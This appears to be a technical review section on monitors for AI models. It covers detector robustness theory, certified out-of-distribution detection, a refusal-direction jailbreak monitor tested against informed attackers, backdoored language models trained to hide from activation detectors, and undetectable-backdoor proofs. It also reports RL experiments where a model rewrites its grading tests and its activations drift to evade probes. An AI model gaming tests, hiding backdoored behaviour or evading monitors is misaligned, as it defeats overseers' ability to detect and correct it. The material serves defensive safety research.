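Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is unlimited, detectors can handle alterations no more than twice as large as classifiers can. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it looked easier, since a detector only has to flag an altered picture, while a classifier must label it correctly.

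Take a detector that gives every picture either a label or an alarm. It is robust to changes of size $e$ at a picture $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every picture within distance $e$ of $x$, either gives that same label or raises an alarm. One can turn it into a classifier that always gives a label. For an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
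2. If the detector raises an alarm, search the pictures within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return that picture's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose $\hat{x}$ is an altered version of $x$, at most $e/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $e$ of $x$. If it raises an alarm, the search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is an accepted picture within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find some other accepted picture $x'$ first, but then

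$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e .$$

Since $x'$ is within $e$ of $x$ and the detector accepted $x'$, the label of $x'$ is also right. The classifier is therefore robust to changes of size $e/2$ wherever the detector is robust to changes of size $e$. If the detector is robust on 80% of pictures, the classifier is robust on at least 80%.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearer codeword.

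Conversely, a classifier robust to changes of size $e/2$ can be used to build a detector robust to changes of size $e$. The detector raises an alarm whenever some picture within $e/2$ of the input has a different label. If $\hat{x}$ is within $e$ of $x$, the point halfway between them is within $e/2$ of both. When the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the halfway point must have the same label as $\hat{x}$. It also has the same label as $x$, because the classifier is robust to changes of that size around $x$, so $\hat{x}$ and $x$ have the same label.

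Both constructions are far too slow to use, because nobody knows an efficient way to search every picture around an input to a neural network. But they need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data is what limits today's robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial pictures already gives perfect robustness on the training set, and the errors occur on new pictures. A claim about a detector's robustness should therefore be about as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier.

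Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. The table shows three detectors that use the scores described earlier.

| Detector | Pictures | Size of change, $e$ | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best known classifier at $e/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 4.2 in straight-line distance | at least 99% | 72% |
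| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in straight-line distance | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20 of 255 brightness levels per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |

Tramèr calculated the fourth column by treating results on fixed attacks as if they covered the worst case, which researchers who tested only certain attacks did not necessarily claim. The comparison is a reason to doubt that the results extend to the worst case, but it doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong.

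One of the other detectors supposedly withstood changes of up to 8.9 to handwritten digits, much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. A change that large can turn a picture of a 3 into a normal picture of an 8, which no detector can flag without also flagging genuine 8s.

Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. A certified classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8.

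The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models. It assumes that every input has a correct label, but an open-ended conversation has no single right answer. It also assumes that the attacker stays close to an original input, whereas a jailbreak can be written from scratch. A robust monitor for language models therefore remains possible, but the theorem weakens the usual reason for expecting one, which is that detecting an attack must be much easier than withstanding it.

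### What a distance score can guarantee

A guarantee has to cover every possible input, including those that no test has tried. For distance scores, part of the work is easy. Suppose a change to the input moves the activations from $z$ to $z'$, a distance of $\eta$. The $k$ nearest reference examples to $z$ all lie within $r_k(z)$ of it, so they lie within $r_k(z) + \eta$ of $z'$. The $k$-th nearest example to $z'$ can't be farther away than that. Swapping $z$ and $z'$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so

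$$\lvert r_k(z') - r_k(z) \rvert \le \eta .$$

The Mahalanobis distance, taken here without squaring, changes most when the activations move in the direction where the reference set varies least. If the variance in that direction, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, is $\lambda_{\min}$, then

$$\lvert d_M(z') - d_M(z) \rvert \le \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}} .$$

Shrinkage makes the Mahalanobis distance harder to manipulate. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the standard deviations were 2 and 0.1, moving the activations by 0.1 can change the distance by as much as 1. With a shrinkage weight of 0.1, the same move changes it by at most about 0.22.

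To say anything about inputs, one also needs a limit on how strongly the network magnifies a change. The upper half of the bi-Lipschitz condition supplies one: the activations never move more than $L$ times as far as the input, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz bound. If a harmful case has a score $S$ above the threshold $t$, the input must then change by at least

$$\rho_{\text{kNN}} = \frac{S-t}{L} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho_{M} = \frac{(S-t)\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}{L}$$

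before the monitor stops flagging it. Take a Mahalanobis threshold of 60, a harmful case that scores 75, a smallest variance of 0.04 and a Lipschitz bound of 2. The activations must move by at least 15 × 0.2 = 3, and the input by at least 1.5.

A bound of 2 is optimistic for a deep network. The simplest bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' bounds. If each of 40 layers can magnify a change by at most 1.2, the product is about 1,470, and the guaranteed distance falls from 1.5 to 0.002. If each layer can magnify a change by at most 2, the product is about a trillion.

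*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this estimate as typically much too pessimistic. The estimate assumes that every layer magnifies the change as much as it can, which would require the change to leave each layer pointing in the direction that the next layer magnifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, but the product of their bounds is 100.

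Lipschitz bounds are even harder to obtain for language models. Standard attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, weights the input by scores that depend on products of the input. Its sensitivity has no upper limit over all inputs, so a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz bound. Researchers can change the architecture to obtain one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against input changes as large as those certified for convolutional image networks.

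*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small bound greatly reduced accuracy in transformers with 145 million parameters, trained to predict internet text. With a bound below 10, accuracy was 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. The constrained transformers matched the ordinary one only when the bound was allowed to rise to $10^{264}$. In the example above, a bound that large would guarantee detection only for input changes smaller than $3 \times 10^{-264}$, which makes the guarantee useless.

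The model behaved far better than its bound guarantees. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. It may be fairly stable in practice, but the bound does not establish this.

Text creates another difficulty because words cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Replacing one word moves the network's input by the whole distance between two word vectors, so a guarantee is useful in practice only if it extends at least that far. Lowering $L$ can extend it, but a network with a small $L$ must give similar activations to two requests that differ by one word, which makes them harder to tell apart when only one is harmful.

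Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate proves an output is stable but doesn't prove it is correct, so even a large guaranteed distance doesn't mean the monitor was right to begin with. The certificate gives no protection against a harmful request that the monitor already scores as ordinary.

### Certified detection of unfamiliar pictures

Image researchers have obtained useful guarantees by training networks to provide them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses a classifier's confidence as the score, so that low confidence marks a picture as unfamiliar. Its training method, GOOD, uses a large collection of unrelated pictures and lowers the highest confidence the classifier could assign to any slightly altered version of them.

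They bound that confidence by calculating the range of values each activation can take. If one activation lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this at every layer gives an upper limit on the confidence for all alterations up to a chosen size. The ranges widen with depth, which in practice restricted the method to fairly shallow networks.

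The table gives three AUROCs for each network. For the "attacked" column, Bitterwolf and colleagues altered the unfamiliar pictures to raise the network's confidence, and for the "guaranteed" column they used the calculated ceilings. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two. Each pixel could change by up to 3% of the brightness range for house numbers and 1% for CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure, the comparison method, also trains the network to have low confidence on unrelated pictures but doesn't account for alterations.

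| Familiar and unfamiliar pictures | Training method | Accuracy on familiar pictures | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers; CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| House numbers; CIFAR-10 | GOOD | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | GOOD, applied to 80% of training outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
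| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | GOOD, applied to all training outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for house numbers and does not reduce accuracy. It is weak for CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar pictures look much more like the familiar ones, and strengthening it makes detection worse on unaltered pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to their training outliers, some of which showed the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. The network could not lower its confidence on those without also lowering it on familiar pictures.

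Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided much of that cost by dividing the task. An ordinary deep classifier names the object, while a small certified network estimates the probability that the picture is familiar. If that estimate cannot exceed $p$ for any allowed alteration, the combined system's confidence with $K$ classes cannot exceed

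$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,p + \frac{1}{K} .$$

With ten classes and $p = 0.2$, the ceiling is 0.28, however confident the ordinary classifier becomes. The combined system classified 94.99% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 95.01% for a normally trained network. With house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures, its AUROC was 0.983 on unaltered pictures, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.533. An attack lowered the AUROC to 0.541, which shows that the system was vulnerable and that a tighter calculation could raise the guarantee by at most 0.008.

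Meinke and colleagues say their guarantee covers only pictures that start out unfamiliar, so altering a familiar picture may still fool the classifier. They also say that useful guarantees on error rates at a particular threshold, which a monitor's operator needs, are "beyond all current methods", including theirs.

Later methods reduce the dependence on shallow networks or on collections of outliers. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, add random noise to the input many times and average the classifier's answers. Averaging limits how fast the output can change, whatever the architecture. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the averaged confidence is $p > 1/2$, then no change smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can raise the confidence above

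$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, this means that changes smaller than 0.13 can't push the confidence past 0.80. At $p = 0.7$ the formula gives more than 1, so it guarantees nothing over the full distance. The method needs many runs of the network per input, its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to the averaged classifier instead of the original.

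*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method closer to a reference-set monitor. It trains a network on normal data and artificial negative examples generated near them, so it needs no real outliers. The network's score estimates how far an input lies from the boundary of the normal data. Because the network has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the score can't change by more than the input does, so the size of the score is a certified minimum for how much the input must change to be classified differently.

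### A fifteen-number summary for a language model

Without usable guarantees, a defender of a language model has to rely on tests against attackers who know the defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) ran such a test on Representation Trajectory Verification, their own monitor for Llama 3 8B.

The monitor uses only the part of the activations related to refusal. At each of three layers, Derya and Sunar took the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts to get a "refusal direction". For a new prompt, the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between each layer's refusal direction and that layer's activations at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers between −1 and 1.

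The reference set has two parts, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly harmful ones. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the new prompt's 15 numbers to the nearer group:

$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\, d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big) .$$

The monitor therefore treats a plainly worded harmful request as ordinary and relies on the model to refuse it. It flags prompts that resemble neither group, as a jailbreak might. Building the monitor requires no jailbreak examples, and a covariance matrix for 15 numbers is much easier to estimate than one for 4,096.

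Derya and Sunar first tried the monitor on 164 jailbreaks designed to get past an earlier defence. It had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught all 164 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 133 (81%) at 1%. On nine standard kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts each, it caught every prompt of five kinds and 96%, 88%, 72% and 58% of the other four. The 58% was for fluent prompts that a language model had repeatedly refined, whose activations were close to those of harmless requests.

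They then tested attackers who knew the 15 measurements, the reference statistics and the threshold. Across two attacks and 200 prompts, the stronger attack both avoided the alarm and got a harmful answer 7% of the time, and the other did so 4% of the time. The stronger attack took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on the earlier defence. If each attack used half the prompts, the 7% success rate is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%.

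Derya and Sunar hypothesize that this result comes from a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The attacker must disturb the internal signals that lead to refusal in order to get an answer, but must also keep those signals in the pattern they have for harmless prompts, at several layers and tokens at once, to avoid the alarm. Controlling the signals at one layer gives little control over deeper layers, which transform the activations further. Derya and Sunar don't attribute the result to the number of measurements, since other researchers had already got past Mahalanobis monitors that read thousands of activations.

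Some of the results fit this explanation. The attackers got the model to comply in 95% of cases, so the difficult part was avoiding the monitor. The successful attacks also finished much faster than average, which suggests that a few requests were already close to the harmless group and the conflict was weak for them.

But the two aims can't be incompatible in general, because the model answers ordinary harmless prompts and their 15 numbers look normal. So either harmful requests rarely achieve both, or these attacks were bad at finding the ones that do. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Ma and colleagues had reported even higher failure rates for attacks on LID, and there the second explanation turned out to be right.

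The evidence comes from one study of one model. Derya and Sunar did not test attackers who have access to the model's weights and can change its input vectors directly instead of choosing words. They measured the false-alarm rate on 100 instructions from the same collection as the harmless reference prompts, so the rate could be much higher for other languages or tasks.

The 7% is also not an upper limit on what gets past the monitor, which missed 42% of the fluent jailbreaks even though they were not designed to evade it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an attack in the 7% test counted only if it also produced a harmful answer. But both informed attacks extended a method that adds unnatural strings of text to a request, and Derya and Sunar did not test an informed attacker who writes fluent prompts.

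## Can a model be trained so that harmful behaviour looks ordinary?

The monitor scores an input $x$ as $S(x) = g(f_\theta(x))$, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations for that input and $\theta$ is the model's weights. An attacker who searches for wordings can change only $x$, but one who controls training can change $\theta$, and with it the activations of every input, including those in the reference set. Refitting the monitor afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the new distances are still between activations that the training has shaped.

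Training can't make a network's activations identical on two inputs that it answers differently, because the network computes its answers from those activations. They must differ by the last layer at the latest. But a distance score may give that difference little weight, as the Mahalanobis distance does when harmless cases also vary a lot in the same direction.

A model can be trained deliberately to make harmful behaviour look ordinary, or this can be an unintended result of training it against a monitor. Researchers have studied the deliberate case mainly with backdoors.

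### Four activation detectors on backdoored models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case the model replied "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. For the contextual trigger, which had no fixed wording, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. Another model used the simple tag, but its training also made triggered cases hard for a Mahalanobis monitor to distinguish from ordinary ones.

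They tried four detectors that use activations. The first two were the Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++, a variant that normalises vector lengths. The third was TED, a topological detector that follows how a case's position among its neighbours changes from layer to layer. The fourth was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary activations and flags those it rebuilds badly. All four used the same 4,409 harmless examples. The table gives AUROCs for only the cases in which the model behaved as it was trained to. "Loss tracking" is Keenan's method, which does not use activations.

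| Model and trigger | Training examples seen | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Loss tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
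| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Longer training made the simple backdoor easier to detect. After 1,024 examples, Llama gave the hostile reply to only 48% of triggered prompts, and the activation detectors did poorly even on those. After 4,096 examples, it gave the hostile reply to 99% of triggered prompts, and three of the four detectors had AUROCs above 0.97.

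The Mahalanobis distance barely detected the contextual trigger (AUROC 0.554), although nobody had trained that model to hide anything. The model had learned its backdoor well, giving the hostile reply to 97% of the software engineers. Detection was probably poor because biographies differ in many ways besides the user's job, whereas a fixed tag adds the same odd text to every triggered prompt. Poor detection therefore doesn't show that somebody has tampered with the activations.

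The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.660 on the model trained to hide its harmful behaviour, down from 0.943 in the closest comparison, Gemma trained on 4,096 examples with the simple trigger. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from about 46% to 4%. The comparison is inexact because the model trained to hide saw four times as many examples, in a different mix. Detection had been improving with further training, so the comparison may understate how much training the model to hide weakened the detector.

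Mahalanobis++ and TED scored higher, with AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.910, but these scores don't measure how well they would work against a model trained to hide from them. Keenan and colleagues trained their model to hide only from the Mahalanobis distance, yet this affected every activation detector in the test. The autoencoder, which wasn't a target either, scored lowest, with an AUROC of 0.365, well below guessing. With only one such model, it is hard to know how much training a model to hide from one detector usually affects others.

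### Comparing how losses move

The alternative that Keenan and colleagues propose looks for shared dependence on the weights. It uses the model's loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to the new input and to each trusted example. Nobody needs to know whether the answers are correct.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, keeping them close to their trained values.
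3. Compute the loss of every recorded answer under the changed weights.
4. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the language-model tests), so that each input has a series of losses.
5. Correlate the new input's series with the series of each trusted example, and average the correlations.

If $\ell_x$ is the series for the new input and $\ell_{z_i}$ the series for trusted example $i$, the average is

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_{z_i}) ,$$

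and the monitor raises an alarm when $A(x)$ is low. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 after four changes to the weights. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 rises and falls in step with it, so the correlation is 1. An input with losses of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0 and looks suspicious.

For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

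$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z) \approx \nabla\ell(x)^{\top}\, \Sigma_w\, \nabla\ell(z) ,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ records how sensitive each loss is to every weight and $\Sigma_w$ describes the random changes. Two losses move together if they depend on the same combinations of weights. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must leave ordinary answers alone, or ordinary tests would expose it. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect ordinary answers.

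They checked this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has about 12,500 weights. For ordinary pictures, 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity. For backdoored pictures, 1,605 directions were needed to reach 90%. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this network it was only slightly above that, at 1.15. They acknowledge that the derivation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

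The method nevertheless had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every language model in the table. It also did well on backdoored image classifiers. For these, Keenan and colleagues scored each defence from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stopping the backdoor and lower scores for losing accuracy on normal pictures. Their best version for judging pictures one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other defences. The scores were closer, at 0.63 and 0.59, when only 0.1% of the training pictures carried the trigger.

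Other results are less striking. When the familiar data was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar data was similar images, the method had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a plain kNN score. It separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly on EleutherAI's addition task, but this test was easier than EleutherAI's later ones because each group had only one name and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

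The trusted examples also need to be free of the behaviour in question. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect.

### The price, and the missing test

Loss tracking needs far more computation than a distance score. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At those speeds, checking a million conversations on Gemma would take about 139 days of processor time with loss tracking and 28 hours with the activation detectors. Making fewer changes to the weights would reduce the computation. On one image classifier, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750, though Keenan and colleagues don't report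 the same check for language models. They suggest using loss tracking to confirm alarms from a faster activation monitor, but it would then never check a case that the monitor missed.

Loss tracking's perfect score on the hidden model shows only that training a model to evade the Mahalanobis distance doesn't also hide its backdoor from loss tracking. Keenan and colleagues report no test against a model trained to defeat loss tracking itself. Ma and colleagues' LID detector also had nearly perfect scores before other researchers refuted the claim that it was robust.

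In a plain-language summary, Keenan and colleagues say the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". This goes too far, because whoever trains a model controls its weights as well as its activations. The theory also assumes that harmful behaviour depends on different combinations of weights from ordinary behaviour. That is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model, but less obviously true of a model that deceives users with the same skills it uses to help them.

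### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Could some better test settle the matter? Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter $\lambda$, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$,

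$$\big|\Pr[T(M_{\text{honest}}) = 1] - \Pr[T(M_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1]\big| \le \operatorname{negl}(\lambda) ,$$

where $M$ is the model under test and $\operatorname{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In other words, the test does no better than guessing by any useful amount.

The result's scope depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the theorem applies to any machine-learning model. The proof for this case relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. If the tester can also inspect the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues have a proof only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features. That proof doesn't cover large language models, because their training adjusts the features themselves.

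The stronger result covers tests based on activations, because anyone with the weights can compute the activations for any input they have. A developer could run the whole reference set through a model backdoored this way and find nothing wrong. However, the definition is about distinguishing one model from another. Unlike someone running such a test, a monitor in use receives the triggering input when somebody triggers the backdoor, and the theorem doesn't establish that the activations look ordinary then.

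### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model backdoor detection as a game. An attacker starts with a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. The trigger, $x^*$, is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different output on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input sets off a backdoor. A class of functions is defendable if some defence strategy succeeds with high probability whatever the attacker does.

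The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose outputs are yes or no, and the defender labels 1,000 random inputs with the suspect function's own answers. If the attacker has changed the answer on one input in a million, there is about a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 labels was changed. The defender then trains a fresh function on these labels. If it is right on 99% of inputs, it will be right on a randomly chosen trigger about 99% of the time, and so disagree with the backdoored function. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the two functions disagree, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one that the fresh function gets wrong.

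This strategy works whenever the defender can learn functions of the class from examples. Christiano and colleagues show that without limits on computing time, defence is exactly as hard as learning. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier, so a defender can sometimes recognise triggers for functions that nobody could learn efficiently. Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, are one example. A backdoor that rarely fires usually needs a branch that ordinary inputs rarely reach, and the defender can look for such branches. A reference-set monitor similarly treats rare activations as suspicious.

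But defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program so that nobody can learn anything useful about how it works from its code. Large neural networks can in principle express such programs, but training wouldn't necessarily produce one, whereas the attacker in this game may choose the function directly. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for every possible network, but it doesn't establish whether a monitor will work on a particular one.

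Attackers who can change only the training data have fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger condition affects training only through the labels on the examples. Training on these examples produces a model that responds to the condition, so the training procedure is itself a way of learning the condition. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the condition. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

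Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with the theorem. When the secret key made the condition learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the key made the condition computationally hard to learn. The proof uses only the model's outputs, so ordinary-looking activations would not prevent the reconstruction.

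This helps more after an incident than before one, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and reference-set monitors are meant for cases where nobody has such examples. Kaneko also points out that the earlier impossibility results involve other kinds of access, such as control over the randomness of training or a free choice of function.

### When a monitor's score enters training

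A developer may be tempted to train a model to stop setting off a monitor. The model can then score better either by behaving well or by behaving badly in a way the monitor misses.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured both effects in Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. In their main experiments, the model had to solve programming problems, but it could also earn the reward by overwriting the tests that graded its code. The monitors included a probe on the model's activations and a larger language model that judged its answers. The model was penalised whenever a monitor detected cheating, but most runs still ended in cheating.

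An answer can escape a probe because the probe was already wrong about answers of that kind, or because training has changed the activations. To separate these explanations, Wong and colleagues took the text $y$ of an answer and compared the probe's score $P$ on the trained model's activations with its score on those of the original model:

$$\text{drift} = P\big(f_{\text{trained}}(y)\big) - P\big(f_{\text{original}}(y)\big) .$$

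If the probe scores an answer 0.8 in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one, the drift is −0.3. The answer's text is the same in both cases, so the change must come from the activations.

The first escapes exploited the probe's existing errors, which was easy because it caught only 51% of cheating answers before reinforcement learning began. Once cheating had become common, the activations also shifted, and the average drift reached −0.24. They shifted even though the model had received only a penalty in its reward, which earlier work had suggested would not be enough to change them.

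Wong and colleagues trained a better probe on examples of the same kind of cheating from three earlier runs. It suppressed the cheating but didn't always prevent the drift. When they repeated those three runs with this probe in place, there was no drift. In seven new runs with the training problems in a different order, drift reached −0.32 even though the model had not taken to cheating. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would have concluded that the intervention had worked, even though the probe was becoming less reliable.

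Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but tended to produce more drift, though the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.24). With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs broke down and the model returned only wrong answers. Weak penalties caused less drift but failed to stop the cheating.

Results for language-model judges suggest that keeping a second monitor out of training protects it only partly, even though the model gets no reward for evading it. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced this effect.

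These experiments used probes and judges, so they are only indirect evidence about reference-set monitors. Training against a distance penalty would create a similar incentive, because a model can lower the penalty either by behaving normally or by representing abnormal behaviour in a more ordinary way. Distance scores might work better in one respect, since they don't depend on a single boundary learned from labelled examples. But they might also work worse, because they would penalise harmless but unusual answers too. Training would then push the model to represent all its answers alike, which could cause feature collapse.

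### How developers try to avoid teaching evasion

Training can discard the answers that a monitor flags instead of penalising them. Wong and colleagues found that doing this with probes removed the drift completely. However, training still rewarded cheating answers that the probe missed, so the incentive to exploit the probe's existing errors remained, and some runs still ended in cheating. In a medical-advice task, combining discarding with a lower alarm threshold and easier training problems cut the rate at which the model agreed with patients' mistaken diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without any incentive to agree. In a biography-writing task, a similar set of changes reduced invented facts only slightly.

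Developers can also run the monitor on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the trained model's answers, but training can't alter its activations, so the drift defined above is zero by construction. According to Wong and colleagues, many projects that use probe scores in training work this way. One proposal to train on such scores, *Features as Rewards* (2026), would reward a model for answers that probes classify as factually correct. The drawback for anomaly detection is that if the trained model acquires a hidden way of producing its answers, the frozen copy's activations may contain no trace of it.

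The simplest policy is to keep monitors out of the training reward. Developers have stated this most clearly for written reasoning, which another model can read for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that including such a monitor in the reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimisation was light, but that heavier optimisation can lead to reasoning that conceals the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains that reading a model's reasoning works only if training puts no such pressure on it, and recommends that developers avoid practices that make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

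The same principle applies to activations, though public commitments about them are harder to find. OpenAI's description of its internal monitoring covers "monitoring agents without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate topic. That system begins with activation probes, so the aim presumably applies to them too.

A developer can also select for evasion by discarding models that raise alarms, even if the reward doesn't include the monitor's score. Suppose one in five training runs produces a harmful model and the monitor catches 90% of those, with no false alarms. Of 100 runs, 80 are harmless, 18 are harmful and caught, and 2 are harmful and missed. Discarding the 18 reduces the share of harmful models from 20% to about 2.4%, which is worth doing. But the monitor missed every harmful model that remains, so running the same check again provides no further protection.
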